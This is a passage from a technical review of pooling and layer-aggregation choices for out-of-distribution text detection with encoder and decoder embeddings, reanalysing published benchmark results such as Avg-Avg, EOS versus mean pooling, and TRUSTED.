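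| Average | 96.74 / 17.42 | 97.04 / 14.82 | 97.38 / 13.26 | 99.25 / 3.12 |

In the last layer, the token average scores only 0.30 points higher than CLS in average AUROC, and it scores lower on TREC-10. The published averages include no measure of spread between seeds, so a difference this small could be noise.

Averaging over tokens alone lowers FAR95 by 2.60 points on average, and averaging over layers alone lowers it by 4.16. Doing both, which Chen and colleagues call Avg-Avg, lowers it by 14.30 points, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. On 20 Newsgroups, neither change has much effect alone, but Avg-Avg cuts FAR95 from 15.75% to 1.35%. About two thirds of the average improvement comes from SST-2, since IMDB and TREC-10 had little room for improvement.

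Chen and colleagues say they have no strict theoretical justification for the method. One likely explanation for its results is that the CLS vector starts identical in every text and picks up information about the other tokens only through attention, layer by layer. In the early layers, ordinary token vectors still largely reflect the words themselves, so their average roughly summarizes the text's vocabulary. Averaging over layers includes that summary in the final vector only if the detector also averages over tokens.

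Another experiment in the same paper shows that the early CLS vectors do contain some evidence of novelty. Chen and colleagues computed a separate Mahalanobis distance in each of the twelve layers and added up the distances, instead of averaging the layers' vectors. Each distance is scaled by the variation in its own layer, so small differences in early layers count fully. With CLS vectors, this reduced the average FAR95 from 13.26% to 7.24%, and the FAR95 on 20 Newsgroups from 15.67% to 2.62%. With token averages, adding distances was slightly worse than averaging vectors (3.78% against 3.12%).

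CLS trails the token average by about ten points of FAR95 when the detector averages vectors across all layers, but by only 3.5 when it sums distances across them. With summed distances, CLS is ahead by a fraction of a point on IMDB and TREC-10, though on SST-2 it still misses nearly twice as many OOD texts (26.09% against 13.58%). Much of the apparent advantage of averaging tokens therefore comes from how the detector combines the layers.

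The exact set of layers seems to matter less. For the SST-2 model, Chen and colleagues searched for the best layer combination of each size, always with token averages. The AUROC rose at first, then stayed roughly level beyond four layers. It peaked at seven layers, only 0.3 points above the result for all twelve. These maxima are optimistic because the search used the OOD test data, which a real detector wouldn't have. In a preliminary test of SST-2 against 20 Newsgroups, averaging the first and last layers raised the AUROC from 93.17% to 98.65%, and averaging all twelve raised it to 99.99%.

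### Five encoders and one loss

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison between the last-layer CLS vector and Avg-Avg on four more encoders. The averages over the four datasets are:

| Encoder | CLS, last layer | Avg-Avg | Gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | 93.65 | 98.33 | 4.68 |
| DistilRoBERTa-base | 95.84 | 99.20 | 3.36 |
| RoBERTa-base | 96.74 | 99.25 | 2.51 |
| RoBERTa-large | 96.83 | 99.21 | 2.38 |
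| BERT-base | 97.50 | 98.45 | 0.95 |

Avg-Avg does better than the CLS baseline in 19 of the 20 combinations of encoder and dataset. The exception is BERT on TREC-10, where the AUROC drops from 99.26% to 98.81%. The gain shrinks steadily as the CLS baseline improves, as a ceiling effect would produce, and all five encoders end up between 98.3% and 99.3%. These experiments changed token and layer pooling together, and only RoBERTa-base has separate figures for averaging tokens.

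The claim that Avg-Avg beats earlier methods also needs some care. Chen and colleagues report a FAR95 of 3.12% for Avg-Avg and 12.45% for Zhou and colleagues' margin loss, but they got the second figure by re-running the method themselves. Zhou and colleagues had reported 2.0% with the same encoder. The two papers used different data. For SST-2, for example, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on 67,349 examples and Chen and colleagues on 6,920, and the OOD collections overlap only in part. These results don't show which method is better, but the comparison of pooling rules doesn't depend on that.

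### New surroundings and new topics

The main benchmark mixes two kinds of difference. In a background shift, the classes stay the same but the style, source or format changes, as when a film-review classifier meets reviews of kitchen appliances. In a semantic shift, the surroundings stay the same but the text belongs to a class that the model has never seen. Chen and colleagues tested two pairs of each kind:

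| Normal texts | OOD texts | Average length in tokens | CLS, last layer | Avg-Avg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | IMDB film reviews | 19 and 230 | 69.86 | 97.57 |
| SST-2 film reviews | Product reviews | 19 and 20 | 75.46 | 82.26 |
| News on five topics | News on 36 other topics, same source | 30 and 29 | 83.41 | 83.83 |
| CLINC requests | Requests outside the known intents | 8 and 9 | 97.58 | 97.88 |

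Avg-Avg adds almost 28 points of AUROC for IMDB but less than half a point for new topics in the same news source. The second figure is more relevant to someone who wants to detect unfamiliar subjects in texts that otherwise look familiar.

Fine-tuning explains much of this pattern. A sentiment classifier should give the same answer for a positive sentence and a positive page, so its training rewards it for ignoring the difference in length. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared detectors on RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered the Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC from 93.29% to 72.25% for background shifts, but raised it from 74.22% to 88.54% for semantic shifts.

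Uppaal and colleagues found the same trade-off. Without fine-tuning, the first-token vector of RoBERTa separated newsgroup posts from the RTE sentence pairs with an error rate of 0%, compared with 24.8% for the best fine-tuned version. But fine-tuning raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC from 55.0% to 87.7% on new topics within one news source.

Some of the evidence was already in the 2022 paper by Chen and colleagues, which also tested SimCSE, an embedding model that uses the CLS vector of the last layer. On 20 Newsgroups, the unsupervised version had a FAR95 of 0.00% before fine-tuning and 19.56% after fine-tuning on the newsgroup labels. On TREC-10, fine-tuning lowered it from 62.68% to 2.69%. A single first-token vector can therefore separate whole newsgroup posts from other texts well. On that dataset, Avg-Avg largely recovers information that fine-tuning had removed from the last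 CLS vector, and its low error on TREC-10 shows that it also keeps the benefits of fine-tuning. For someone who doesn't need a classifier, though, the advantage of averaging over CLS may be much smaller than the 2022 benchmark implies.

### Length as a shortcut

SST-2 and IMDB both contain film reviews, but the average IMDB review is twelve times as long. A detector that only counted tokens would probably separate them well. If averaging makes the vector encode length more accurately, some of the 28-point gain may come from the token count rather than from how the reviews are written.

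Chen and colleagues' probing experiment makes this plausible. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property of a text from its vector, and its accuracy indicates how easily the property can be recovered. For sentence length, the probe's accuracy was 48.63% on the last-layer CLS vector and 91.31% on the Avg-Avg vector, the largest increase among the ten properties tested. Averaging over tokens alone gave 61.69%, and averaging over layers alone gave 67.74%, so combining them again improved accuracy by more than the two separate gains added together.

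One plausible cause is that RoBERTa marks word order by adding a learned position vector to each token. The CLS token always comes first, so its position vector is the same whatever the length of the text. An average over 230 tokens also averages 230 position vectors, which gives a different result from averaging the first 19. The difference should be clearest in the early layers, which Avg-Avg includes.

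In the follow-up paper, Chen and colleagues note that IMDB and SST-2 differ in text length. As they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, the AUROC for IMDB gradually fell, and so did the accuracy of the probes for sentence length and word order. They treat length as one of several general linguistic features that fine-tuning damages. Length may account for a large part of Avg-Avg's gain, but this is an inference from these results, and neither paper tests it.

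Length can't be the whole explanation. Avg-Avg improves detection of product reviews by 6.80 points, even though they are as short as SST-2 reviews. In the main benchmark, the six OOD collections for SST-2 include translation and reasoning texts that average 21 or 22 tokens, hardly longer than the reviews. Avg-Avg's AUROC averages 97.75% over the six collections, so it can't be below 86.5% on any of them. Avg-Avg must therefore detect more than length in these short texts.

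The problem extends to other pairs in the benchmark. IMDB reviews average 230 tokens, while five of the six OOD collections for IMDB average 48 or fewer. 20 Newsgroups texts average 289 tokens, while six of their seven OOD collections average 48 or fewer. A high score on these pairs could reflect style, subject, length or all three. Comparing texts of similar length would help separate these explanations. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) describes such a check on Qwen3-0.6B, a small text-generating model. The strong raw separation between normal and anomalous texts did not remain when texts were compared within shared length ranges. Matching by length also changes which texts remain in the sample, so the check isn't a causal test, and it did not compare CLS with token averages. Still, it suggests that the SST-2 and IMDB result should be repeated on reviews of equal length before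 anyone attributes it to pooling.

### Later comparisons on encoders

Later studies neither repeat the four-way comparison on fine-tuned encoders nor overturn its result. Uppaal and colleagues compared the first token with the token average on seven OOD collections, using 20 Newsgroups as the normal texts and apparently without fine-tuning. On six of the seven, both rules had AUROCs of at least 99.9%, so they could differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. On the seventh, IMDB, the first token had a higher AUROC (98.8% against 98.6%), but the average had a lower error rate (0.8% against 1.9%). These results are consistent with the first token falling behind mainly after fine-tuning, but with scores so close to 100%, the test would have missed a moderate advantage for either rule. In the benchmark by Xiao and Fan, BERT's first-token (CLS) vector and its token average each score higher on six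 of twelve datasets.

One objection to averaging comes from outside novelty detection. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (2025) uses the CLS vector because averaged vectors varied very little between texts. The paper attributes this to common words, which appear in most texts and make their averages similar. A Mahalanobis detector is less affected because it scales each deviation by the usual variation between texts.

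The more recent study of averaging in encoders by Hara and colleagues includes no OOD test, so the evidence favoring the token average over CLS for novelty detection in fine-tuned encoders still comes mainly from one paper. Its result is clear for token averaging combined with layer averaging, but weak for token averaging alone.

### One odd word

Every OOD text in these benchmarks differs from the in-distribution data from beginning to end, and averaging handles such diffuse shifts well. The AUROCs therefore don't measure whether either pooling rule preserves an anomaly confined to one part of a text.

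In the detection tests, the closest thing to a localized anomaly is a request that differs from a familiar one by a word or two. CLINC150 has a known intent for sending text messages. Podolskiy and colleagues found that their detector, which used a single vector per request, wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message", in which the verb makes the request a new one. The request resembles the known ones in almost every respect, and at five words it is too short for length to be the difficulty. Avg-Avg barely improves on CLS for this dataset (97.88% against 97.58%), and the overall figures don't separate such near misses from requests that are plainly off-topic.

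Chen and colleagues' probes provide a more direct measurement, although they weren't designed as novelty tests. One probe classifies sentences by whether a noun or verb has been replaced at random, and another by whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on both.

| Vector | Replaced word | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|
| CLS, last layer | 57.77 | 74.92 |
| Token mean, last layer | 59.71 | 79.21 |
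| CLS, all layers | 57.67 | 78.88 |
| Token mean, all layers | 63.77 | 88.42 |

The token mean does better than CLS on both probes, whether it comes from the last layer or all of them, so averaging preserves some trace of a small change here. Attention may help by spreading the trace to neighbouring words. But even the best vector reveals a replaced word only 64% of the time.

That accuracy also comes from a probe trained on 100,000 labelled examples, including examples of the change it was looking for, whereas a novelty detector has only ordinary texts to learn from. The probes also worked on single sentences, where one word is a sizeable share of the tokens. Chen and colleagues didn't test a replaced word in a 230-token review, where it would make up less than half a per cent of the average.

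## Last token against token average in large language model embeddings

Most large language models have no CLS token, so the usual choice is between the last token (EOS) and an average. The main comparison of the two for novelty detection is Xiao and Fan's benchmark, which they revised in August 2026. They pooled the token vectors of seven- or eight-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral models by EOS, mean and position-weighted mean, then ran ten general-purpose detectors on the pooled vectors. The detectors included the k-nearest-neighbour score but not the Mahalanobis distance. Xiao and Fan conclude that EOS has "significant advantages" over both averages in most cases.

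### How a text generator becomes an embedding model

The three models in the benchmark come from the LLM2Vec project, in which BehnamGhader and colleagues turn a decoder into an embedding model in three steps.

The first step removes the causal restriction. A decoder's attention mask fixes which positions each token can draw on, and BehnamGhader and colleagues replace it with a matrix of ones, so that every token can draw on every other. This confuses most models, which have never had access to later tokens. On MTEB, a general benchmark of 56 embedding datasets, LLaMA-3 drops from 44.0 with causal attention to 30.6 without it. Mistral rises from 42.5 to 46.9, even with no further training. (Both comparisons use a weighted mean before the change and a plain mean after it.)

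The second step, masked next token prediction (MNTP), trains the model to use the later tokens it can now attend to. Some tokens in Wikipedia text are hidden, and the model learns to predict each one from the vector one position earlier, as in ordinary text generation. The third step is SimCSE, a contrastive method. The model processes the same sentence twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and training pulls the two resulting vectors together while pushing them away from those of other sentences. The vectors are mean-pooled, so this step trains the average directly and the last token only indirectly.

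The benchmark includes each model in three versions: after MNTP alone, after MNTP and SimCSE, and after MNTP and supervised contrastive training. All three lack the causal mask, so an advantage for EOS in this benchmark may not hold for an unmodified decoder. On general embedding tasks, averages beat EOS with the causal mask in place, and BehnamGhader and colleagues also found mean pooling best for the converted models. Xiao and Fan's conclusion therefore contradicts the advice that comes with the embeddings.

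### Six wins in nine

Xiao and Fan publish an AUROC for every combination of embedding, pooling rule and dataset, averaged over the ten detectors. The averages of those figures over all twelve datasets are:

| Model | Training | EOS | Mean | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | MNTP | 60.7 | 62.7 | 62.1 |
| LLaMA-2 | MNTP, SimCSE | 79.8 | 73.9 | 73.8 |
| LLaMA-2 | MNTP, supervised | 80.8 | 78.0 | 77.9 |
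| LLaMA-3 | MNTP | 75.6 | 71.1 | 71.0 |
| LLaMA-3 | MNTP, SimCSE | 68.3 | 71.3 | 71.4 |
| LLaMA-3 | MNTP, supervised | 79.2 | 80.8 | 80.2 |
| Mistral | MNTP | 76.2 | 71.4 | 70.5 |
| Mistral | MNTP, SimCSE | 76.3 | 69.1 | 68.9 |
| Mistral | MNTP, supervised | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.0 |

EOS beats the mean in six of the nine rows, by 2.8 to 7.2 points, and loses in the other three, by 1.6 to 3.0. "Most cases" is accurate, but if each row were a coin flip, EOS would win at least six of the nine about a quarter of the time. Xiao and Fan tested the differences between detectors for statistical significance but report no such test for pooling rules. Their second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, gives the same six wins and three losses. EOS on LLaMA-2 and the mean on LLaMA-3, both with supervised training, tie for the best result.

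EOS's three losses to the mean are not very robust either, because five of the twelve datasets come from DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, with a different class as the normal one each time. If DBpedia is counted only once, EOS leads by 1.7 points on LLaMA-3 with SimCSE and ties with the mean on LLaMA-2 with MNTP. The mean still leads only on the supervised version of LLaMA-3, by 0.9 points. Averaged over all nine embeddings, EOS leads by 2.4 points with the datasets as published and by 3.5 with DBpedia counted once.

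### Two datasets supply most of the lead

Averaging over the nine embeddings instead shows where EOS does better. The last column counts the individual comparisons in which EOS beats the mean.

| Normal texts | Anomalous texts | EOS | Mean | EOS wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology abstracts (Web of Science) | Abstracts from other sciences | 58.4 | 48.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam messages | 84.6 | 74.6 | 9 of 9 |
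| Emails from two Enron accounts | Emails from many other accounts | 78.9 | 74.5 | 7 of 9 |
| Posts from 19 newsgroups | For-sale notices | 58.4 | 54.8 | 8 of 9 |
| Reuters items on earnings and acquisitions | Reuters items on other topics | 83.1 | 82.9 | 5 of 9 |
| One class of DBpedia entries (five datasets) | Four other classes | 85.2 | 84.9 | 26 of 45 |
| Positive IMDB film reviews | Negative ones | 49.7 | 50.4 | 3 of 9 |
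| Positive SST-2 film reviews | Negative ones | 62.6 | 63.0 | 4 of 9 |

Web of Science and the text messages account for 70% of the total difference between the two rules. Without them, EOS's lead over the mean shrinks from 2.4 points to 0.9. The gap varies much more in individual results than in the averages. On Web of Science, EOS scores 63.8% and the mean 39.7% with the SimCSE version of Mistral, but with the supervised version of LLaMA-3, EOS scores 56.2% and the mean 63.6%. The mean's largest lead is 19 points, on a DBpedia dataset with the SimCSE version of LLaMA-3.

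With mean pooling on Web of Science, seven of the nine embeddings score below 50% AUROC, so the detectors tend to rate abstracts from other sciences as more ordinary than the psychology abstracts they were fitted on. The averaged vectors still differ between the two groups, and reversing the ranking would turn an AUROC of 39.7% into 60.3%, close to the 63.8% that EOS achieves. The detectors may rank the groups in the wrong order because the other abstracts lie nearer the centre of the reference vectors or in a denser region. In practice there would be no way to know that the scores should be reversed, so the loss is real, but it doesn't happen because averaging dilutes the difference between the groups.

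On the text messages, the position-weighted mean beats the plain mean for eight of the nine embeddings, by 5.2 points on average over all nine, although it is slightly worse on the benchmark as a whole. Giving more weight to later tokens therefore helps on this dataset, and using only the last token usually helps more. This may be because spam often ends with a number to call or a code to send, but Xiao and Fan didn't test where in the message the evidence lies.

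### Training against pooling

Training makes more difference than the pooling rule. Averaged over the three models, going from MNTP alone to supervised contrastive training raises the AUROC from 70.8% to 79.8% with EOS and from 68.4% to 78.4% with the mean. After supervised training, the two pooling rules differ by only 1.4 points. LLaMA-2 benefits most, gaining 20 points with EOS. After MNTP alone, it scores below averaged GloVe vectors (66.1%) under every pooling rule. GloVe is an older method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Mistral is the exception, because the choice of training version changes its EOS average by at most 3.1 points, while pooling changes the SimCSE version by 7.2.

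The SimCSE results are a reason not to choose an embedding by its general benchmark score. SimCSE raises the MTEB average by 9.7 points for LLaMA-2 and by 7.4 each for LLaMA-3 and Mistral. But with mean pooling, it improves novelty detection by 11.2 points for LLaMA-2 and only 0.3 for LLaMA-3, and makes Mistral 2.3 points worse. With EOS, LLaMA-3 loses 7.3 points, nearly all because of DBpedia, where its EOS average falls from 87.8% to 71.0% while its mean-pooled average stays at about 83%. One possible explanation is that SimCSE trained the average and changed the last vector as a side effect. But the EOS vectors of LLaMA-2 and Mistral had the same training without any such drop, so this can't fully explain the loss.

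Xiao and Fan suggest a shortcut for people who can't test every combination. The table of AUROCs for one dataset, with embeddings as rows and detectors as columns, is close to low-rank, so a few patterns reproduce most of it. They hid half the entries and predicted them from the rest, with an average error of between 2.5% and 7.0% depending on the dataset. Some of this accuracy is automatic, since a table with 70% in every entry would have rank one and be perfectly predictable. The predictions are accurate enough to rule out a bad embedding but not to choose a pooling rule, because an error of 3.5% on an AUROC of 70% is about 2.5 points, as large as the average difference between EOS and the mean.

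The choice of detector also matters. Xiao and Fan name the k-nearest-neighbour score as the best detector on average, at 90.7%, but that figure uses the best of the 33 embeddings on each dataset, chosen using the test results. Averaged over all embeddings, the k-nearest-neighbour score reaches 77.7%, slightly behind autoencoders (78.9%) and a local density method (78.3%). ECOD, which examines each dimension separately, scores only 63.1%. The published pooling results weight all ten detectors equally, so they reflect a typical detector more than the one a careful user would pick.

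### The last token of an unmodified decoder

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested the original LLaMA models at four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and kept their causal attention. They used the vector of the last token, the counterpart of the CLS vector in encoders, and scored it by Mahalanobis distance and by cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between vectors. They also tried two scores based on the model's confidence in its predicted label.

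Without fine-tuning, both distances reached an AUROC of at least 99% at every model size in two tests where the OOD texts came from other datasets. The normal texts were SST-2 reviews in one test and newsgroup posts in the other. The confidence scores were far worse, sometimes below chance. A harder test split the banking requests in CLINC150 by intent and treated half of the intents as new. With the Mahalanobis distance, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 89.6% and the 65-billion-parameter model reached 95.1%. On travel requests, they reached 89.5% and 95.9%.

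The last token of a causal decoder can therefore separate whole texts of different kinds very well. This doesn't show that it is better than an average, because Liu and colleagues chose it by analogy with CLS, and a score of 99% leaves almost no room for another rule to do better. The requests with new intents leave more room, but they are only about eight tokens long, so there is little text for the last token to summarise or for an average to dilute.

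Uppaal and colleagues found little difference between RoBERTa's first token and its token average, but a much larger effect from the choice of score. For new topics within a single news source, the pretrained model's first-token vector gave an AUROC of 55.0% with the Mahalanobis distance and 81.6% with the nearest-neighbour score. The vectors therefore contained a good deal of evidence of novelty that the Mahalanobis distance did not capture.

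### Uneven geometry

Such gaps between scores suggest that the distribution of embeddings in space affects detection. In many language models the vectors are anisotropic, meaning they crowd into a narrow cone, with a few directions accounting for most of the variation. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because the 10 they share is much larger than the difference between them. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

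A standard remedy for crowding among the vectors is whitening, which subtracts the mean and rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) measured the crowding as the average cosine similarity between random pairs of vectors. It was 0.19 for GloVe and much higher for models whose vectors depend on context, such as GPT-2, but whitening reduced it to 0.04 or less in all seven models tested. The Mahalanobis distance has this correction built in, since it equals the ordinary distance from the centre after whitening, but the nearest-neighbour score does not.

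Fihey, Labeau and Mozharovskyi (2026), in *Enhancing Two Steps Textual Anomaly Detection through Anisotropy Mitigation*, applied this idea to novelty detection, using MTEB classification tasks recast as anomaly detection. They report that models trained to place similar texts close together suit the task, partly because the geometry of their vectors fits the assumptions of classical detectors, and that a simple post-processing step on the embeddings improves detection significantly. The first finding agrees with the strong results of supervised contrastive training in Xiao and Fan's benchmark. It is harder to reconcile with the mixed effect of SimCSE there, because SimCSE also trains for similarity.

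Reducing anisotropy doesn't always help. According to *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), evenly spread embeddings tend to suit similarity and retrieval tasks, while classification and clustering benefit from tight groups. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) found that whitening in every direction, the most aggressive correction, made all the tested models worse on embedding tasks. One likely reason is that full whitening also magnifies directions in which the texts hardly vary, which may be mostly noise.

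Liu and colleagues argue instead that LLaMA's vectors, unlike BERT's, are isotropic, because cosine distance works so well on them. Their results support this only weakly. Without fine-tuning, cosine distance beat the Mahalanobis distance on the new intents with the two larger models but lost to it with the two smaller ones. After fine-tuning on one SST-2 example per class, cosine distance did far better (95.4% against 50.0%), but the Mahalanobis distance was bound to struggle there because a single example per class provides no within-class variation to measure. Cosine distance can also work well on vectors confined to a narrow cone, as long as OOD texts are slightly less similar to the reference texts than ordinary texts are.

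Averaged vectors and last-token vectors from the same model can be distributed quite differently, and Xiao and Fan describe no step between pooling and detection that would correct for this. Some of EOS's lead could therefore come from a distribution that suits the ten detectors rather than from better retention of the evidence. The reversed rankings on Web of Science suggest this. Whitening both kinds of vector before comparing them would help to settle the question.

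### Negative reviews among positive ones

Every anomaly in Xiao and Fan's benchmark is a whole document from another class. The film reviews come closest to a small signal, because negative and positive reviews share the same subject, vocabulary and format, and sometimes only a few words show whether the reviewer liked the film.

Neither pooling rule works well on the IMDB reviews, where EOS and mean pooling score between 43.7% and 56.5% across the nine embeddings. On the much shorter SST-2 reviews, the supervised versions reach 67% to 72% with either rule. This would fit the idea that the reviewer's verdict has less effect on the embedding of a longer text, but the evidence is weak because the two collections also differ in other ways.

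When prompted, the models can tell a good review from a bad one. In a smaller experiment, Xiao and Fan gave the chat version of Mistral a prompt containing 100 normal texts and asked it to rate how abnormal new ones were. It scored 73.1% on IMDB and 82.1% on SST-2, while a nearest-neighbour detector on Mistral's supervised embeddings scored 54.7% and 53.7% on the same samples. LLaMA-3 scored 80.9% on SST-2 but exactly 50% on IMDB, as if it had given every review the same rating. Across all twelve datasets, however, the embedding detector averaged 79.2% and prompting Mistral averaged 55.9%. Prompting did well when the anomaly was a change of sentiment, which the model already has a concept for, and badly when it was a different topic.

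Detection still fails on these reviews when the tokens are kept separate for longer. CVDD, a method that learns several attention-weighted summaries of the word vectors in normal texts, scored 46.7% on IMDB with GloVe and 47.6% with BERT. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2026) reports 48.6% for CVDD on another film-review dataset, and 57.7% for FATE, a method that learns from a few labelled anomalies. Training only on positive reviews gives a detector no basis for weighting the verdict above the film's genre or the reviewer's style, which vary between reviews regardless of the verdict.

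## Which layer to read

Most detectors pool token vectors from the model's last layer. Fine-tuning shapes that layer most directly for the model's task, so that layer can lose differences in wording, grammar and format that don't matter to the task. Earlier layers must still contain those differences, because the model starts from the words.

In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) tracked how novelty detection changed during fine-tuning. They saved BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa classifiers at several points between 1,000 and 20,000 training steps and ran novelty detectors on each version. The classifiers had converged by 3,000 steps, and their validation loss did not rise afterwards. Detection still got worse with longer training, except for the Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa. A classifier's vectors can therefore lose evidence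 of novelty without any rise in validation loss. Colombo and colleagues recommend stopping training early.

### Three ways to combine layers

A detector can use several layers at once instead of relying on the last one. Suppose a model has three layers, and each represents a text as a single number instead of a long vector. For ordinary texts, these numbers are independent and centre on 0, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 4.

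One option is to average the layers' vectors and then compute a distance. A text with the values 5, 0 and 0 is very unusual in the first layer and ordinary in the other two, and its average is 1.67. The averages of ordinary texts have a standard deviation of 1.41, mostly because of the third layer, so the text is only 1.18 standard deviations from their mean.

Another option is to compute a distance in each layer and combine the distances. The same text is 5, 0 and 0 standard deviations out in the three layers, so its mean is 1.67 and its maximum is 5. The table compares it with a text that is 1.8 standard deviations out in every layer. The last row gives the threshold that flags 5% of ordinary texts.

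| Text | Values in the three layers | Averaged vectors | Mean of layer scores | Highest layer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual in one layer | 5, 0, 0 | 1.18 | 1.67 | 5 |
| Slightly unusual in all | 1.8, 1.8, 7.2 | 2.55 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Threshold | | 1.96 | 1.42 | 2.39 |

Averaging the vectors misses the first text, and taking the highest score misses the second, much as with tokens. Averaging the scores catches both here, but a single high score would count for less with more layers. Real layers are also far from independent, because each builds on the previous layer's output.

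The third option is to learn a weight for each layer. The first text lies 4.4 standard deviations out when the vectors are weighted 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but only 0.16 out when the weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so the result depends on what the weights are learned from. Learning them from labelled anomalies works only for anomalies of the same kind. The alternative is to treat each text's list of layer scores as a new vector, learn from ordinary texts which combinations of scores are normal, and check each new vector for novelty. An isolation forest does this by repeatedly splitting the reference data at a random cut-off in a randomly chosen layer's scores. Unusual texts end up alone after few splits.

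### How the best layer moves

Darrin and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, tested all three ideas on fine-tuned classifiers. Their benchmark has 27 datasets in English, French, German and Spanish, with 2 to 150 classes each, which they combined into about 180 pairs of normal and OOD data. The classifiers were based on six versions of BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. The OOD texts always come from a different dataset than the normal texts, so every anomaly is a whole text.

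For a classifier trained on the SST-2 film reviews, the researchers plotted each layer's AUROC against several OOD collections. The shape of the curve varied by collection, and the last layer rarely scored highest. The researchers also examined which layers an isolation forest relied on for a BERT model trained to recognise emotions. The most useful layers for detecting newsgroup posts differed from those for detecting sentence pairs from RTE, and the last layer was not the most useful for either.

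The next table gives average AUROCs in per cent for three novelty scores. The cosine score uses the similarity to the closest reference text. Depth, explained below, measures how central a text is among the reference texts. The oracle is a hypothetical detector that uses the best single layer for the data at hand.

| Score | Last layer | Averaged vectors | Mean of layer scores | Isolation forest | Oracle layer |
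|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 92 | 80 | 74 | 94 | 95 |
| Cosine | 92 | 93 | 93 | 94 | 97 |
| Depth | 66 | 74 | 84 | 89 | 90 |
| All three | 84 | 82 | 84 | 92 | 94 |

Darrin and colleagues stress the bottom row, where the isolation forest scores eight points higher than the last layer and comes within two points of the oracle. Most of that gain comes from the depth score, which does badly on the last layer. With the Mahalanobis distance, even the oracle scores only three points higher than the last layer.

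The last-layer column appears to cover only the English data, because it equals the English results for all three scores and the French results have no last-layer entry. English is also easier. The isolation forest on Mahalanobis scores reaches 95% on English and 88% on French. The table therefore probably understates what the forest adds, but even on English alone, the forest raises the Mahalanobis result only from 92% to 95%.

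Simple ways of combining Mahalanobis scores across layers did much worse than the last layer. On the English data, the mean gave an AUROC of 77%, the maximum 75%, and the minimum exactly 50%, with no variation between tests. A detector gets exactly 50% every time if it gives all texts the same score. That would happen if the detector read the CLS vector and counted the model's input as a layer, since the CLS vector is the same for every text at the input. The mean and maximum may have a related problem, because a layer with very large distances can outweigh the others. But Chen and colleagues got good results by summing Mahalanobis distances over twelve layers, so the problem may be how the distances are scaled rather than the fact that they are combined.

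One combination, from Darrin and colleagues, reached 99% against the oracle's 97%. They computed cosine scores in every layer and then used depth to judge how unusual each text's list of scores was. This can beat the oracle because the oracle uses only one layer at a time. If ordinary texts score either low in every layer or high in every layer, a text that scores low in some and high in others is unusual, even though no single score stands out.

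That result needs replication before anyone relies on it. It is the best of 15 combinations of three scores and five trained aggregators, chosen using the test results, and applying depth to Mahalanobis scores gave only about 81%. A similar combination, with cosine similarity at both stages, gave an AUROC of 100% on the French data, with no variation, while an isolation forest on the same layer scores gave 92%. Cosine scores are particularly risky here because a training text's closest match in the training set is itself. Unless the detector leaves that match out, the reference scores will differ from those of any new text, ordinary or not. The isolation forest's results are less impressive, but it improved on the last layer with all three scores.

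The extra computation is small. Darrin and colleagues measured about a millisecond per text for the isolation forest. Memory is a bigger problem with the Mahalanobis distance, which needs a covariance matrix for every layer. For a 32-layer decoder with 4,096-dimensional vectors, these matrices hold about 540 million numbers, and more if each class has its own matrix.

### Averaged vectors and data depth

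TRUSTED, a method by Colombo and colleagues, averages a text's vectors over all layers and scores the result by its depth among the training texts of the predicted class. To compute the depth, it projects all the averaged vectors onto many random directions. In each direction, it finds the share of those training texts on either side of the new text and keeps the smaller share. The depth is the average of these smaller shares. If the smaller share is 1% in one direction and 49% in another, the depth over those two directions is 0.25. A text near the centre has a depth close to 0.5, and an outlying text has a depth closer to 0.

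Depth uses only the order of the texts in each direction, so once a text lies beyond every reference text, moving it further out doesn't change its depth. The Mahalanobis distance keeps growing as the text moves out. It also requires estimating the covariance, which is difficult when the vectors have hundreds of dimensions and a class has few examples.

Colombo and colleagues compared the two on SST-2, IMDB, TREC-10 and 20 Newsgroups, with three encoders, three random seeds and five stages of training. Each entry gives AUROC and then FPR95, in per cent:

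| Score | Last layer | All layers joined end to end | All layers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 92.6 / 37.8 | 96.1 / 19.1 | 97.0 / 15.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 93.8 / 19.8 | 90.4 / 28.9 | 81.2 / 40.2 |

Averaging the layers raises AUROC by 4.4 points for the depth score but lowers it by 12.6 points for the Mahalanobis distance, so the choice of layers depends on the score. TREC-10 is an exception to these average results, since the Mahalanobis distance on the last layer beats TRUSTED there by 99.0% to 97.6%.

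Colombo and colleagues found that averaging the layers made the Mahalanobis distance perform much worse. They suggest this is because the distance assumes normally distributed vectors, and layer averages may not be normally distributed. But averaging improved the same distance when Chen and colleagues tried it on similar classifiers, so non-normality alone doesn't explain the difference. The studies differ in their training data and in how they fit and select the class distributions, and neither isolates the cause.

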